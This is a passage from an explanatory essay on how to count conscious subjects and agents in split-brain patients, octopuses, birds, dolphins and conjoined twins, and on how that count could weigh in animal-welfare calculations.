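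Brain scans are more ambiguous. Bauer and colleagues examined eight isolated hemispheres with enough intact tissue and found that the default-mode network, which is active when people daydream or remember, still worked as a network. They regard this as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can also persist in coma and under anaesthesia. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues had earlier concluded from similar scans of two patients that the isolated hemisphere was less conscious (*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, 2020).

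A more direct test would be to stimulate the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is. This method detects consciousness in dreaming people, but stimulation could be risky in an epileptic brain. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen also question whether a complex response from an isolated piece of brain would indicate awareness.

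Even if isolated hemispheres are completely unconscious, we can infer little from this about the two halves of an ordinary brain, because both are still connected to the brainstem. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles the lower brain might play in consciousness. It might only switch the cortex on, which something else could also do. Or its activity might be part of what consciousness consists of, in which case no isolated cortex could be conscious. On either account, a hemisphere connected to a working brainstem has something that an isolated one lacks.

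### The duplication argument

Each of Schechter's hemispheric systems is a whole human being minus one hemisphere, so it includes the brainstem. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) sets out her argument that each system has what it needs to be conscious.

1. A person who has just lost her left hemisphere is still conscious.
2. A split-brain patient's right hemispheric system is an intrinsic duplicate of such a person. The two are alike in everything except what surrounds them.
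3. If something is sufficient for conscious experience, so is any intrinsic duplicate of it.
4. So the right hemispheric system is sufficient for conscious experience, and by the same reasoning so is the left.

The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on any theory of what makes a brain conscious. But the phrase "sufficient for" is deliberately weak. Someone who believes in souls could accept every step and still hold that the conscious subject is the soul, which comes with any living human being. Schechter herself says that the argument doesn't prove that there are two subjects. When both hemispheres are present, they may interact so closely that they form one subject, just as a plane with two engines, each sufficient for flight, is still one plane.

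Gottlieb and Fischer explain that Schechter needs further premises to conclude that a split-brain patient has two subjects. These are that every experience belongs to a subject, that two experiences belong to the same subject exactly when they have phenomenal unity, and that they have phenomenal unity exactly when they have access unity. Sperry's patient couldn't report the dollar sign and the question mark together, so the premises imply two subjects. The last premise is open to dispute, as the debate over Sperling's grids of letters showed.

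An ordinary person who sees the same two symbols reports both a dollar sign and a question mark. The premises that imply two subjects in the patient therefore imply that one subject has both experiences in the ordinary person. But they may not rule out smaller subjects within that person. Perhaps the right hemispheric system experiences the dollar sign, and the whole person has that same experience along with the experience of the question mark. This is impossible only if an experience can never belong to two subjects.

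### Are the halves of an ordinary brain duplicates?

The second step of the argument is also weaker for ordinary brains. An ordinary right hemisphere constantly receives signals from the left through the corpus callosum, which affect what its cells do. These signals stop after a hemispherectomy. The remaining hemispheres of the people Kliemann and colleagues scanned are even less like half of an ordinary brain, because they had many years to reorganise. The Wada test avoids this reorganisation but still interrupts the signals.

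Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's left hemisphere with a machine that sent her right hemisphere exactly the signals it would otherwise have received. Her right hemispheric system would then be a true duplicate of half an ordinary person. If she would be conscious, the argument applies to everyone. A sceptic could reply that a machine able to send the correct signals would have to respond to the right hemisphere just as the left one did, so it would be a new left hemisphere. But the machine could instead play a recording that happened to match those signals for one minute. It is hard to believe that the woman would be unconscious for that minute.

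However, if "sufficient for consciousness" means "a separate subject", the duplication argument implies that every ordinary person contains many subjects, which nobody believes. Someone who has lost a finger is conscious, and every person with ten fingers contains a duplicate of someone with nine. Counting every combination of missing fingers, including none, the argument implies 2¹⁰, or 1,024, overlapping subjects in one person.

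The finger example doesn't settle the question for hemispheres. All 1,024 candidates have the same brain, so there is little reason to distinguish their experiences. The two hemispheric systems have different cortex and could in principle have different experiences. But anyone who wants to count subjects still needs a rule for overlapping ones.

### Rules against subjects inside subjects

Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed several such rules, and they disagree about which candidate to exclude.

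| Rule | What it excludes | Applied to an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Hilary Putnam (1967): nothing that feels pain has parts that would each qualify as feeling pain | The whole | If both hemispheric systems qualify, the person feels no pain |
| Theodore Sider (2003): a large part of a conscious thing isn't itself conscious | The parts | The person is conscious and the person minus a finger isn't |
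| Integrated information theory's exclusion rule | Any candidate that overlaps with a higher-scoring one | Depends on the scores |

Putnam wanted to keep a swarm of bees from counting as one thing that feels pain. The result in the table's first row is absurd, so he would have to deny that a hemispheric system qualifies while it is part of a whole person. Sider's rule gives the right answer for fingers, but it is less clear whether half a cortex is a "large part" in his sense.

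The main objection to all of these rules is that they make a part's mind depend on what surrounds it. Suppose a doctor puts a man's left hemisphere to sleep in a Wada test. His right hemispheric system is then conscious without any help from the left. If a rule excluded that system before the test, the rule implies that it became a conscious subject because of a drug that acted on a different part of the brain. A defender can answer that the right hemisphere did change, since it stopped receiving signals from the left. But if a recording replaced those signals, nothing inside the right hemisphere would change.

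The philosopher Ned Block made a similar objection to Putnam's rule in 1978. He imagined tiny creatures who build spacecraft that behave exactly like the particles in our bodies. A woman moves to their part of the universe, eats the local food, and over the years these craft replace the matter in her body. According to Putnam's rule, she would lose the ability to feel pain because her parts can feel it, though her brain would work just as before.

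Sider accepts that consciousness depends on surroundings in this way, as many ordinary concepts do. A house minus one window isn't a second house, although it would be a house if nobody had ever put the window in. He adds that the excluded part still has the internal features that would make it conscious if it stood alone. This makes the rule easier to accept but less interesting, because if half a brain has everything inside it that makes pain hurt, refusing to count it as a subject looks like a choice about words. For the rule to be about more than words, surroundings would have to affect whether there is anything it is like to be the part.

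### Conscious parts in a conscious whole

Luke Roelofs, who would do without a rule, argues in *Combining Minds* (2019) that conscious parts can make up a conscious whole. Gottlieb and Fischer note that Roelofs also appeals to the evidence from hemispherectomy. On Roelofs's view, a whole can have an experience because one of its parts has it, much as a car has a dent because its door has one. The door and the car share a single dent. Likewise, if a man's right hemispheric system feels a pain, he feels that same pain.

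The classic objection comes from William James, who imagined twelve men standing close together, each thinking hard about a different word of a sentence. Nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Roelofs can accept this, because standing close together isn't the right kind of connection. The hemispheres of an ordinary brain continually affect each other's activity, and Roelofs argues that experiences belonging to different subjects can have phenomenal unity. The whole person would then experience both halves of a scene together.

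A harder problem is that an experience seems to change depending on what else is experienced with it. A note sounds different in a chord, and half a face looks different when the other half is there. If the right hemispheric system experiences only its half, it is hard to see how its experience of that half could be the same one the whole person has. A defender might say that signals from the left hemisphere have already changed how the right hemisphere's half looks, so the right hemispheric system experiences that half as belonging to a face without experiencing the rest. This reply is coherent, but the evidence doesn't require it, because the view that only the whole person is conscious predicts the same behaviour.

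In *The disunity of consciousness*, O'Brien and Opie (1998) reject a different assumption, that a normal brain has one place or process that makes things conscious. They compare two common pictures of consciousness to choral music. In one, a single voice sings one note at a time. In the other, many voices sing together, and some process combines them into a single experience. They think both pictures are wrong, and that many sites in the brain each produce their own part of experience.

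O'Brien and Opie argue against the single voice by pointing out that someone on a country walk sees the trees, hears the birds and feels the ground all at once. They think philosophers miss this by confusing consciousness with attention, which does move from one thing to another. A tennis player attends to the ball but still feels the position of her body. When you first notice the hum of a computer fan, you often feel that you had been hearing it already. The fan example is weak evidence, since the brain might have stored the sound unconsciously and made it conscious only when you noticed it.

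Brain damage gives some support to the idea that consciousness arises at many sites in the brain. A small injury can remove a person's experience of colour or movement and leave the rest of vision largely intact. But this could also happen if a central process made everything conscious and the injury cut off one of its inputs.

If O'Brien and Opie are right, we should expect one hemisphere to be able to support consciousness, because it contains many of the sites that produce experiences. But on their view a hemisphere isn't a very natural unit either. Grouping half of the sites together is no more significant than grouping a third of them, unless the sites in the group are much more closely connected to one another than to the rest. That is true of a hemisphere after a surgeon cuts the callosum, but in an ordinary brain the visual areas of the two hemispheres may work together more closely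 than the visual and language areas of one hemisphere do. Also, a site that produces the experience of a fan's hum needn't be a subject that hears it.

### Half an agent

The duplication argument works less well for agency than for consciousness, because agency depends partly on what a thing can do, whereas consciousness may depend only on what is inside it. An isolated hemisphere, for example, could conceivably dream, but it can't act, so there is no behaviour for an agent model to predict.

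A hemispheric system in an ordinary person has a body but doesn't control it alone. When the man in the Wada test picks up a pen while his left hemisphere is anaesthetised, his right hemispheric system is enough to explain why. When he picked one up before the anaesthetic, both hemispheres contributed, and a model of the right one alone would have left out much of what determined the movement. Each hemispheric system could become an agent on its own, but this doesn't mean that he already contained two agents before the anaesthetic.

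Modeling a person with an intact brain as two agents would add a second list of beliefs and goals but predict almost nothing new, as with a split-brain patient at breakfast. The two-agent model might predict that the person responds a few milliseconds later when a signal has to cross the corpus callosum, but a wiring diagram predicts this without assigning goals to either half.

Treating the hemispheres as two agents would be useful if they still wanted different things after sharing what they knew, but there is no good evidence that ordinary people's inner conflicts are usually between the hemispheres. A smoker's craving and his wish to quit, for example, don't seem to be in separate hemispheres. If they were, anesthetizing one hemisphere, as in a Wada test, would temporarily remove one desire and leave the other.

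## Counting minds in octopuses and other animals, and why the count matters morally

Some animals have nervous systems whose parts are loosely connected without any surgery. An octopus has about 500 million nerve cells, a number more typical of a dog than of an invertebrate, and most of them are outside its brain. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, gives these figures:

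| Part | Nerve cells |
|---|---|
| Central brain | 45–50 million |
| Two optic lobes, which process vision | 120–180 million |
| Eight arms | 350 million, or about 44 million each |

A single octopus arm has almost as many nerve cells as the central brain. Yet only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms, compared with around 200 million in the human corpus callosum.

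### What an octopus's arm can do

An octopus's brain chooses an action and starts or stops it, and the arm's own nerves control the details. When researchers electrically stimulated the brain's highest movement centres, several arms made the same movement at once, and they couldn't get just one arm to move. The brain apparently has no point-by-point map of the body. Such a map would be hard to maintain, because the arms have no bones or joints and can bend, stretch or twist anywhere along their length.

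An octopus's arm can do some things without the brain. In 1963 the biologist C. H. F. Rowell found that the suckers on a severed arm went on grasping whatever touched them for up to three hours, and more strongly than in an intact animal. When he pricked a severed arm with a pin, its skin flinched, and the arm pulled away and bent, bringing its suckers towards the pin. Later researchers got severed arms to make movements almost identical to those of an intact octopus.

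But the brain can also control one arm closely. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed that an octopus can guide a single arm through a maze using visual information that only the brain has. *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, a news article from the Okinawa research institute OIST, describes another maze study, in which only the arm inside the maze could detect the information needed to choose the right path. The learning took place in the brain, so the arm must have sent the information there. Gutnick concluded that an octopus has "one brain and eight very clever arms", rather than nine brains.

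### Nine minds or one

The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has made the fullest case that an octopus may have several minds. She counts anything that can coordinate sensing and movement as a simple cognitive system. The arms do this largely by themselves, even after they are cut off. She therefore argues that each of the eight arms is an independent system and not just a part of the brain's system, which makes nine systems with the central brain.

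Carls-Diamante also argues that the arms might be conscious. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella proposed that consciousness helps stop parts of the brain with different aims from pulling the same muscles in different directions. She suggests that this would be even more useful in an arm that can move in almost unlimited ways. The argument is weak, because coordination often happens without consciousness. For example, a circuit in the human spinal cord stops the biceps and triceps from pulling against each other.

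Mather (2021), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, reviews three challenges to the idea that an octopus has one unified consciousness: the two sides of its brain have partly different functions, its arms control much of its behaviour, and its senses can compete. But Mather (2022) concludes that octopuses may have "neural unity". Some evidence for unity is that an octopus that learns a task with one eye can later do it with the other, though less well, so information crosses between the two sides of its brain.

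Mather explains the arms' independence differently. *Octopus consciousness*, another of Mather's 2021 papers, suggests that the details of how the arms move may not normally reach the brain, and so may not reach consciousness. On this view, the octopus is like a person who signs her name without being aware of what each finger muscle is doing. This assumes that only the brain is conscious, which Carls-Diamante questions.

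They disagree less about an intact octopus than about a severed arm. Carls-Diamante accepts that an intact octopus may well have a single field of experience, with anything the arms feel merged into it. An arm's experience would then become separate only when the arm was severed. She presents all of this as speculation meant to encourage research.

### Why the half-brain argument doesn't work for arms

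The duplication argument starts from people who are plainly conscious with only one hemisphere. Gottlieb and Fischer explain that the argument can't start the same way for an octopus's arm, because we don't know of anything like an isolated arm that is conscious.

If octopuses are conscious, one that has lost an arm still is. This shows only that the rest of the animal is enough for consciousness, not whether the arm was conscious too. Similarly, a person who loses a finger stays conscious, but that doesn't show whether fingers feel.

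Gottlieb and Fischer therefore suggest what they call the mind-first strategy:

1. Show that some of the arm's processes are mental, and choose a test for whether two mental states belong to the same mind.
2. Apply the test and count the minds.
3. Use a criterion for consciousness to decide which of those minds are conscious.

They put consciousness last because a mind can do a lot without it. In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan described a patient, PS, who ignored everything on her left after brain damage. They showed her drawings of two houses, one with flames coming out of its left side. She said the houses were the same, but when they asked which one she would rather live in, she consistently chose the one that wasn't burning. The flames affected her choice although she apparently wasn't conscious of them. An octopus's arm could likewise do clever things without feeling anything.

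A drawback of this strategy is that it requires a theory of what makes something a mind and another of what makes a mind conscious, while the duplication argument requires neither.

### Does an arm have a mind, and is it conscious?

Gottlieb and Fischer are willing to grant that an arm's processes are mental, although many people would require more of a mental process than coordinating sensing and movement. They object more to Carls-Diamante's way of counting. She points out that a severed arm still works, whereas a visual cortex removed from the brain could no longer process anything. But the question is how many minds an intact octopus has, and her argument is a bit like saying that an ordinary person has two minds because surgery could produce two.

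Schechter's test, whether mental states affect each other directly, fits the intact animal better. In Gutnick's maze, visual information in the brain guided the arm directly through the nerves, so by this test the arm and the brain look like parts of one mind. Cutting off the arm might then *create* a second mind, much as an amoeba becomes two when it divides.

Suppose, though, that the arms do have minds of their own. Gottlieb and Fischer go through the main theories of consciousness and find no evidence that those minds are conscious:

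| Theory | What an arm would need | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory: a state is conscious if its content is available to many processes, such as planning and decision-making | A workspace of its own | The whole octopus may have a workspace, but nobody has shown that an arm does |
| Higher-order theories: a state is conscious if its owner is aware of being in it | Awareness of its own states | None |
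| Integrated information theory | A higher score than any overlapping system | Unknown, and an intact arm may be outside the highest-scoring system |

They also look for behaviour that might indicate consciousness whichever theory is right. One candidate is rapid-reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two things leads to a reward and then quickly learns the opposite when the rule changes. Octopuses seem able to do this, but there is no evidence that a single arm can.

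Pain would matter most morally. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into octopuses' arms. The octopuses groomed the spot until Crook numbed it with an anaesthetic, and they preferred a chamber where they had received the anaesthetic to one where they had received the acid. This is good evidence that octopuses feel pain. But Crook found that the brain, rather than the arm, processed the signals from the injury. Gottlieb concludes that an octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm itself feeling pain.

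The severed octopus arms that Rowell studied also pulled away from a pin. But the legs of people with complete spinal injuries pull away from stimuli that would normally be painful, even though these people feel nothing in their legs.

### Birds and dolphins

Birds have no corpus callosum. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, call them natural split-brains and ask whether each bird could be two conscious subjects. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), a paper on crows and their relatives, argues that the comparison to split brains is overstated.

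There are good reasons to doubt that birds' brains are divided like those of split-brain patients. Birds' hemispheres have other, smaller connections, and their brains develop without a corpus callosum, whereas a patient such as TJ suddenly loses one that her brain has relied on for years. People born without a corpus callosum usually pass many of the tests that split-brain patients fail. Each of a bird's eyes sends nearly all its signals to the opposite side of the brain, so we can also test whether learning passes between the hemispheres by covering one eye during training and the other afterwards. Pigeons can often, though not always, do with one eye what they learned with the other.

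Dolphins have a corpus callosum, but it is small for the size of their brains. In the 1970s, Lev Mukhametov and colleagues recorded the slow waves of deep sleep in one hemisphere of a dolphin while the other seemed awake. The hemispheres take turns sleeping, and the animal keeps swimming and surfacing to breathe.

A half-asleep dolphin is like a person having a Wada test, so the duplication argument works better for dolphins than for octopuses. If the half-asleep dolphin is conscious, one waking hemisphere and the rest of the animal are enough for consciousness. But this doesn't show that a fully awake dolphin is two subjects, because the two waking hemispheres may work together as one subject.

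A dolphin needs air and wants to stay with its group whichever hemisphere is awake, so a model with one set of goals predicts its behaviour through the whole night. Sleeping in turns therefore doesn't make the hemispheres two agents. A more revealing experiment would be to teach a dolphin something while one hemisphere slept, then test it after the hemispheres switched. If the dolphin had forgotten the lesson and remembered it again after the next switch, we would have a reason to model it as two agents with separate memories.

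### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

The Hogan twins, born in Canada in 2006, are two agents who share some brain connections. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue links their thalami, the parts of the brain that pass most sensory signals to the cortex. People have made remarkable claims about what the twins share, some with much better evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
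| A bridge connects the twins' thalami | Brain scans |
| Each twin's brain responds to some of what the other sees | Comments by one of their doctors to the press about early tests |
| One twin can taste what the other eats, see through her eyes and move some of her limbs | Reports from family members, journalists and documentary makers |

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of the abilities in the last row. The family may well be right, since they have watched the twins every day for years. But split-brain research shows how easily people can pass information without anyone noticing. Each twin can feel the other's head move, and may notice a grimace or a change in her breathing. In a good test, researchers would cover one twin's eyes, show her sister a picture chosen at random from hundreds, and ask the blindfolded twin to name it before her sister had time to give her a hint.

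Suppose the family's story is accurate, and Tatiana tasted the ketchup that only Krista was eating. Both girls then had the same information about the taste, but Krista wanted to keep eating and Tatiana wanted it to stop. Sharing the taste caused their conflict, whereas the conflict among Lewis's beliefs about Princeton disappeared when he put them together. That is a strong reason to model the twins as two agents, however much their brains share.

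The number of subjects also matters for how we treat them. If a needle in Krista's arm hurt both girls, an anaesthetic would spare two people pain.

### Expected numbers of octopus minds

Many people think that everyone's welfare should count equally. If so, hurting an octopus that contained nine subjects who could suffer might be as bad as hurting nine animals with one subject each. Gottlieb studied this possibility for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals. He assumes that an animal has one subject unless there is good evidence for more, and that welfare consists only of conscious experiences that feel good or bad.

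He thinks there is some evidence that the arms have minds, but none that those minds are conscious or can suffer. He gives a probability of 0.025 to the hypothesis that octopuses normally contain up to nine subjects with welfare. If the only alternatives are one subject and nine, the expected number is

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 9 = 1.2

So someone trying to do the most good on average would treat helping 1,000 octopuses as helping 1,200 subjects. The figure of 1.2 subjects per octopus is an average, not the number in any individual octopus.

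Even 1.2 may be too high. Gottlieb points out that the subjects in one animal might differ in how much they can suffer, and that harming one of them might not harm the others. If each arm could suffer only a tenth as much as the central subject, the expected weight of a harm that affected all of them would be

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × (1 + 8 × 0.1) = 1.02

If an injury to one arm hurt only that arm and the central subject, the expected number of subjects hurt would be 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 2, or about 1.03. Uncertainty about how much an octopus can suffer at all is probably much larger than any of these adjustments.

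He also gives a probability of up to 0.1 that a split-brain patient has more than one subject. If those patients had two, the expected number of subjects per patient would be at most 1.1.

### The Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis

These numbers are small because the hypothesis adds only a few subjects. It would be different if a brain might contain thousands. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine the Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis, on which parts of a brain have experiences that the person who talks to us can't access. They set out an argument for it:

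1. Some parts of the brain would be conscious if they were working alone.
2. If a part would be conscious alone, it is still conscious inside a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of the brain are conscious.

The second premise contradicts rules like Putnam's and Sider's, but a thought experiment by Ned Block gives the premise some support. Block imagined giving every person in China a radio and having them together imitate the workings of one human brain for an hour. If the nation then had a mind, the people in it would presumably still have their own.

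The hypothesis seems to favour animals with large brains. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and a chicken's about 220 million, so if the number of subsystems is proportional to the number of cells, humans have roughly 400 times as many. Even a sceptic could then end up with large expected numbers:

| Cells in each subsystem | Probability of each assumption | Expected subjects in a human | Expected subjects in a chicken |
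|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.2 | 17 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1,076 | about 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 68,801 | 177 |

The first row depends only on the two premises, so the human figure is 0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1. The other rows add a third assumption, that 10,000 cells, about the number in some insects, are enough for a conscious subsystem. In the last two rows, raising each probability from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the expected number of human subjects 64 times as large, and nobody has a good way to choose between those probabilities.

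If we also assume that every subsystem feels pain when the whole person does, relieving a human's pain would be about 400 times as important as relieving a chicken's. Fischer and colleagues think this wouldn't change how to divide money between helping humans and helping chickens. They cite estimates that, if a chicken's welfare counts as much as a human's, campaigns for better conditions for farmed chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Even if the lowest estimate were ten times too high, the remaining factor of 500 would still outweigh the factor of 400.

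The hypothesis could also shift concern toward tiny animals, which its supporters may not expect. Theories on which a small group of nerve cells can be conscious also make it more likely that tiny animals are conscious, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants. Someone who set priorities by the expected number of minds might end up spending most of their money on insects, or even mites.

### Why the authors wouldn't act on it

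Fischer and colleagues think the first premise is very unlikely. Many scientific theories of consciousness describe patterns of brain activity that occur when people report experiences. They don't imply that anything with the same pattern is conscious. For example, some researchers link consciousness to signals that travel back and forth between brain areas. Two electrons also influence each other back and forth, but there are no reports from electrons to link that interaction to experience.

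They also object to comparing parts of a human brain with whole insects. A fruit fly has about 200,000 nerve cells, and a human brain has hundreds of thousands of times as many. But a fly's brain evolved to run a whole fly, while 200,000 cells in a human visual area evolved to do one small part of a person's seeing. A part of a human brain with as many cells as a fly's brain therefore doesn't necessarily have a mind like a fly's. A larger brain may use its extra cells to see finer detail rather than to repeat the same experience thousands of times.

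Even conscious subsystems might have no feelings that are good or bad. If they did, we might not know what makes them better or worse off, in which case the possible benefits and harms to them from our actions would cancel out in our calculations.

For these reasons, Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now. They argue that we should give it a low probability, and that a new argument could easily change that probability. Someone could invent an opposite theory, that animals with small brains feel the most intense pain because they cannot dull it. A charity that changed its plans after every such argument would never build up the staff and experience it needs to help anyone.

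### Overlapping subsystems

The expected numbers in the table rest on the assumption that no two subsystems share nerve cells. Without it, the count can vary enormously. If a tiny brain had 20,000 cells in a row, and any 10,000 neighbouring cells were enough for a conscious subject, it would have room for two separate subjects, but 10,001 if they could overlap. This is because a subject could start at any cell from the 1st to the 10,001st. Most of these subjects would be nearly identical to their neighbours.

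The problem gets worse if any set of cells can be a subject. Each extra cell would then double the number of subjects, so a person with ten more nerve cells than her sister would contain 1,024 times as many. That would not be a good reason for a hospital to treat her first.

One way to prevent this is to count each cell towards only one subject, even if several subjects use it. The number of subjects could then grow no faster than the number of cells. This rule avoids absurd results, but it is partly a moral choice about what to count, because no fact about the brain requires us to adopt it.

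Another option is to count experiences. Godfrey-Smith has suggested that an octopus might sometimes house two subjects who share a single pain. If so, adding up each subject's pain would count the same pain twice. If each subject had its own copy, counting both would be correct. Anyone adding up suffering has to determine whether the pain is shared or separate, a question that also arose for split-brain patients.

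### Agents that feel nothing

If only conscious feelings matter, an agent that has none doesn't count, however clever it is. So an octopus's arm could have a mind of its own without adding to the 1.2. Gottlieb and Fischer note that some philosophers doubt that consciousness matters so much, and think having a mind may be enough for something's welfare to count. They have some sympathy with this view, but add that even its supporters often think consciousness makes more welfare possible.

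The view needs a strict standard for what has a mind. We can model a chess program as an agent that wants to win, but we don't harm it by beating it. And if every subagent had its own moral claim, anyone could add to the claims of the dog that sleeps, eats and plays just by writing out another table of probabilities.
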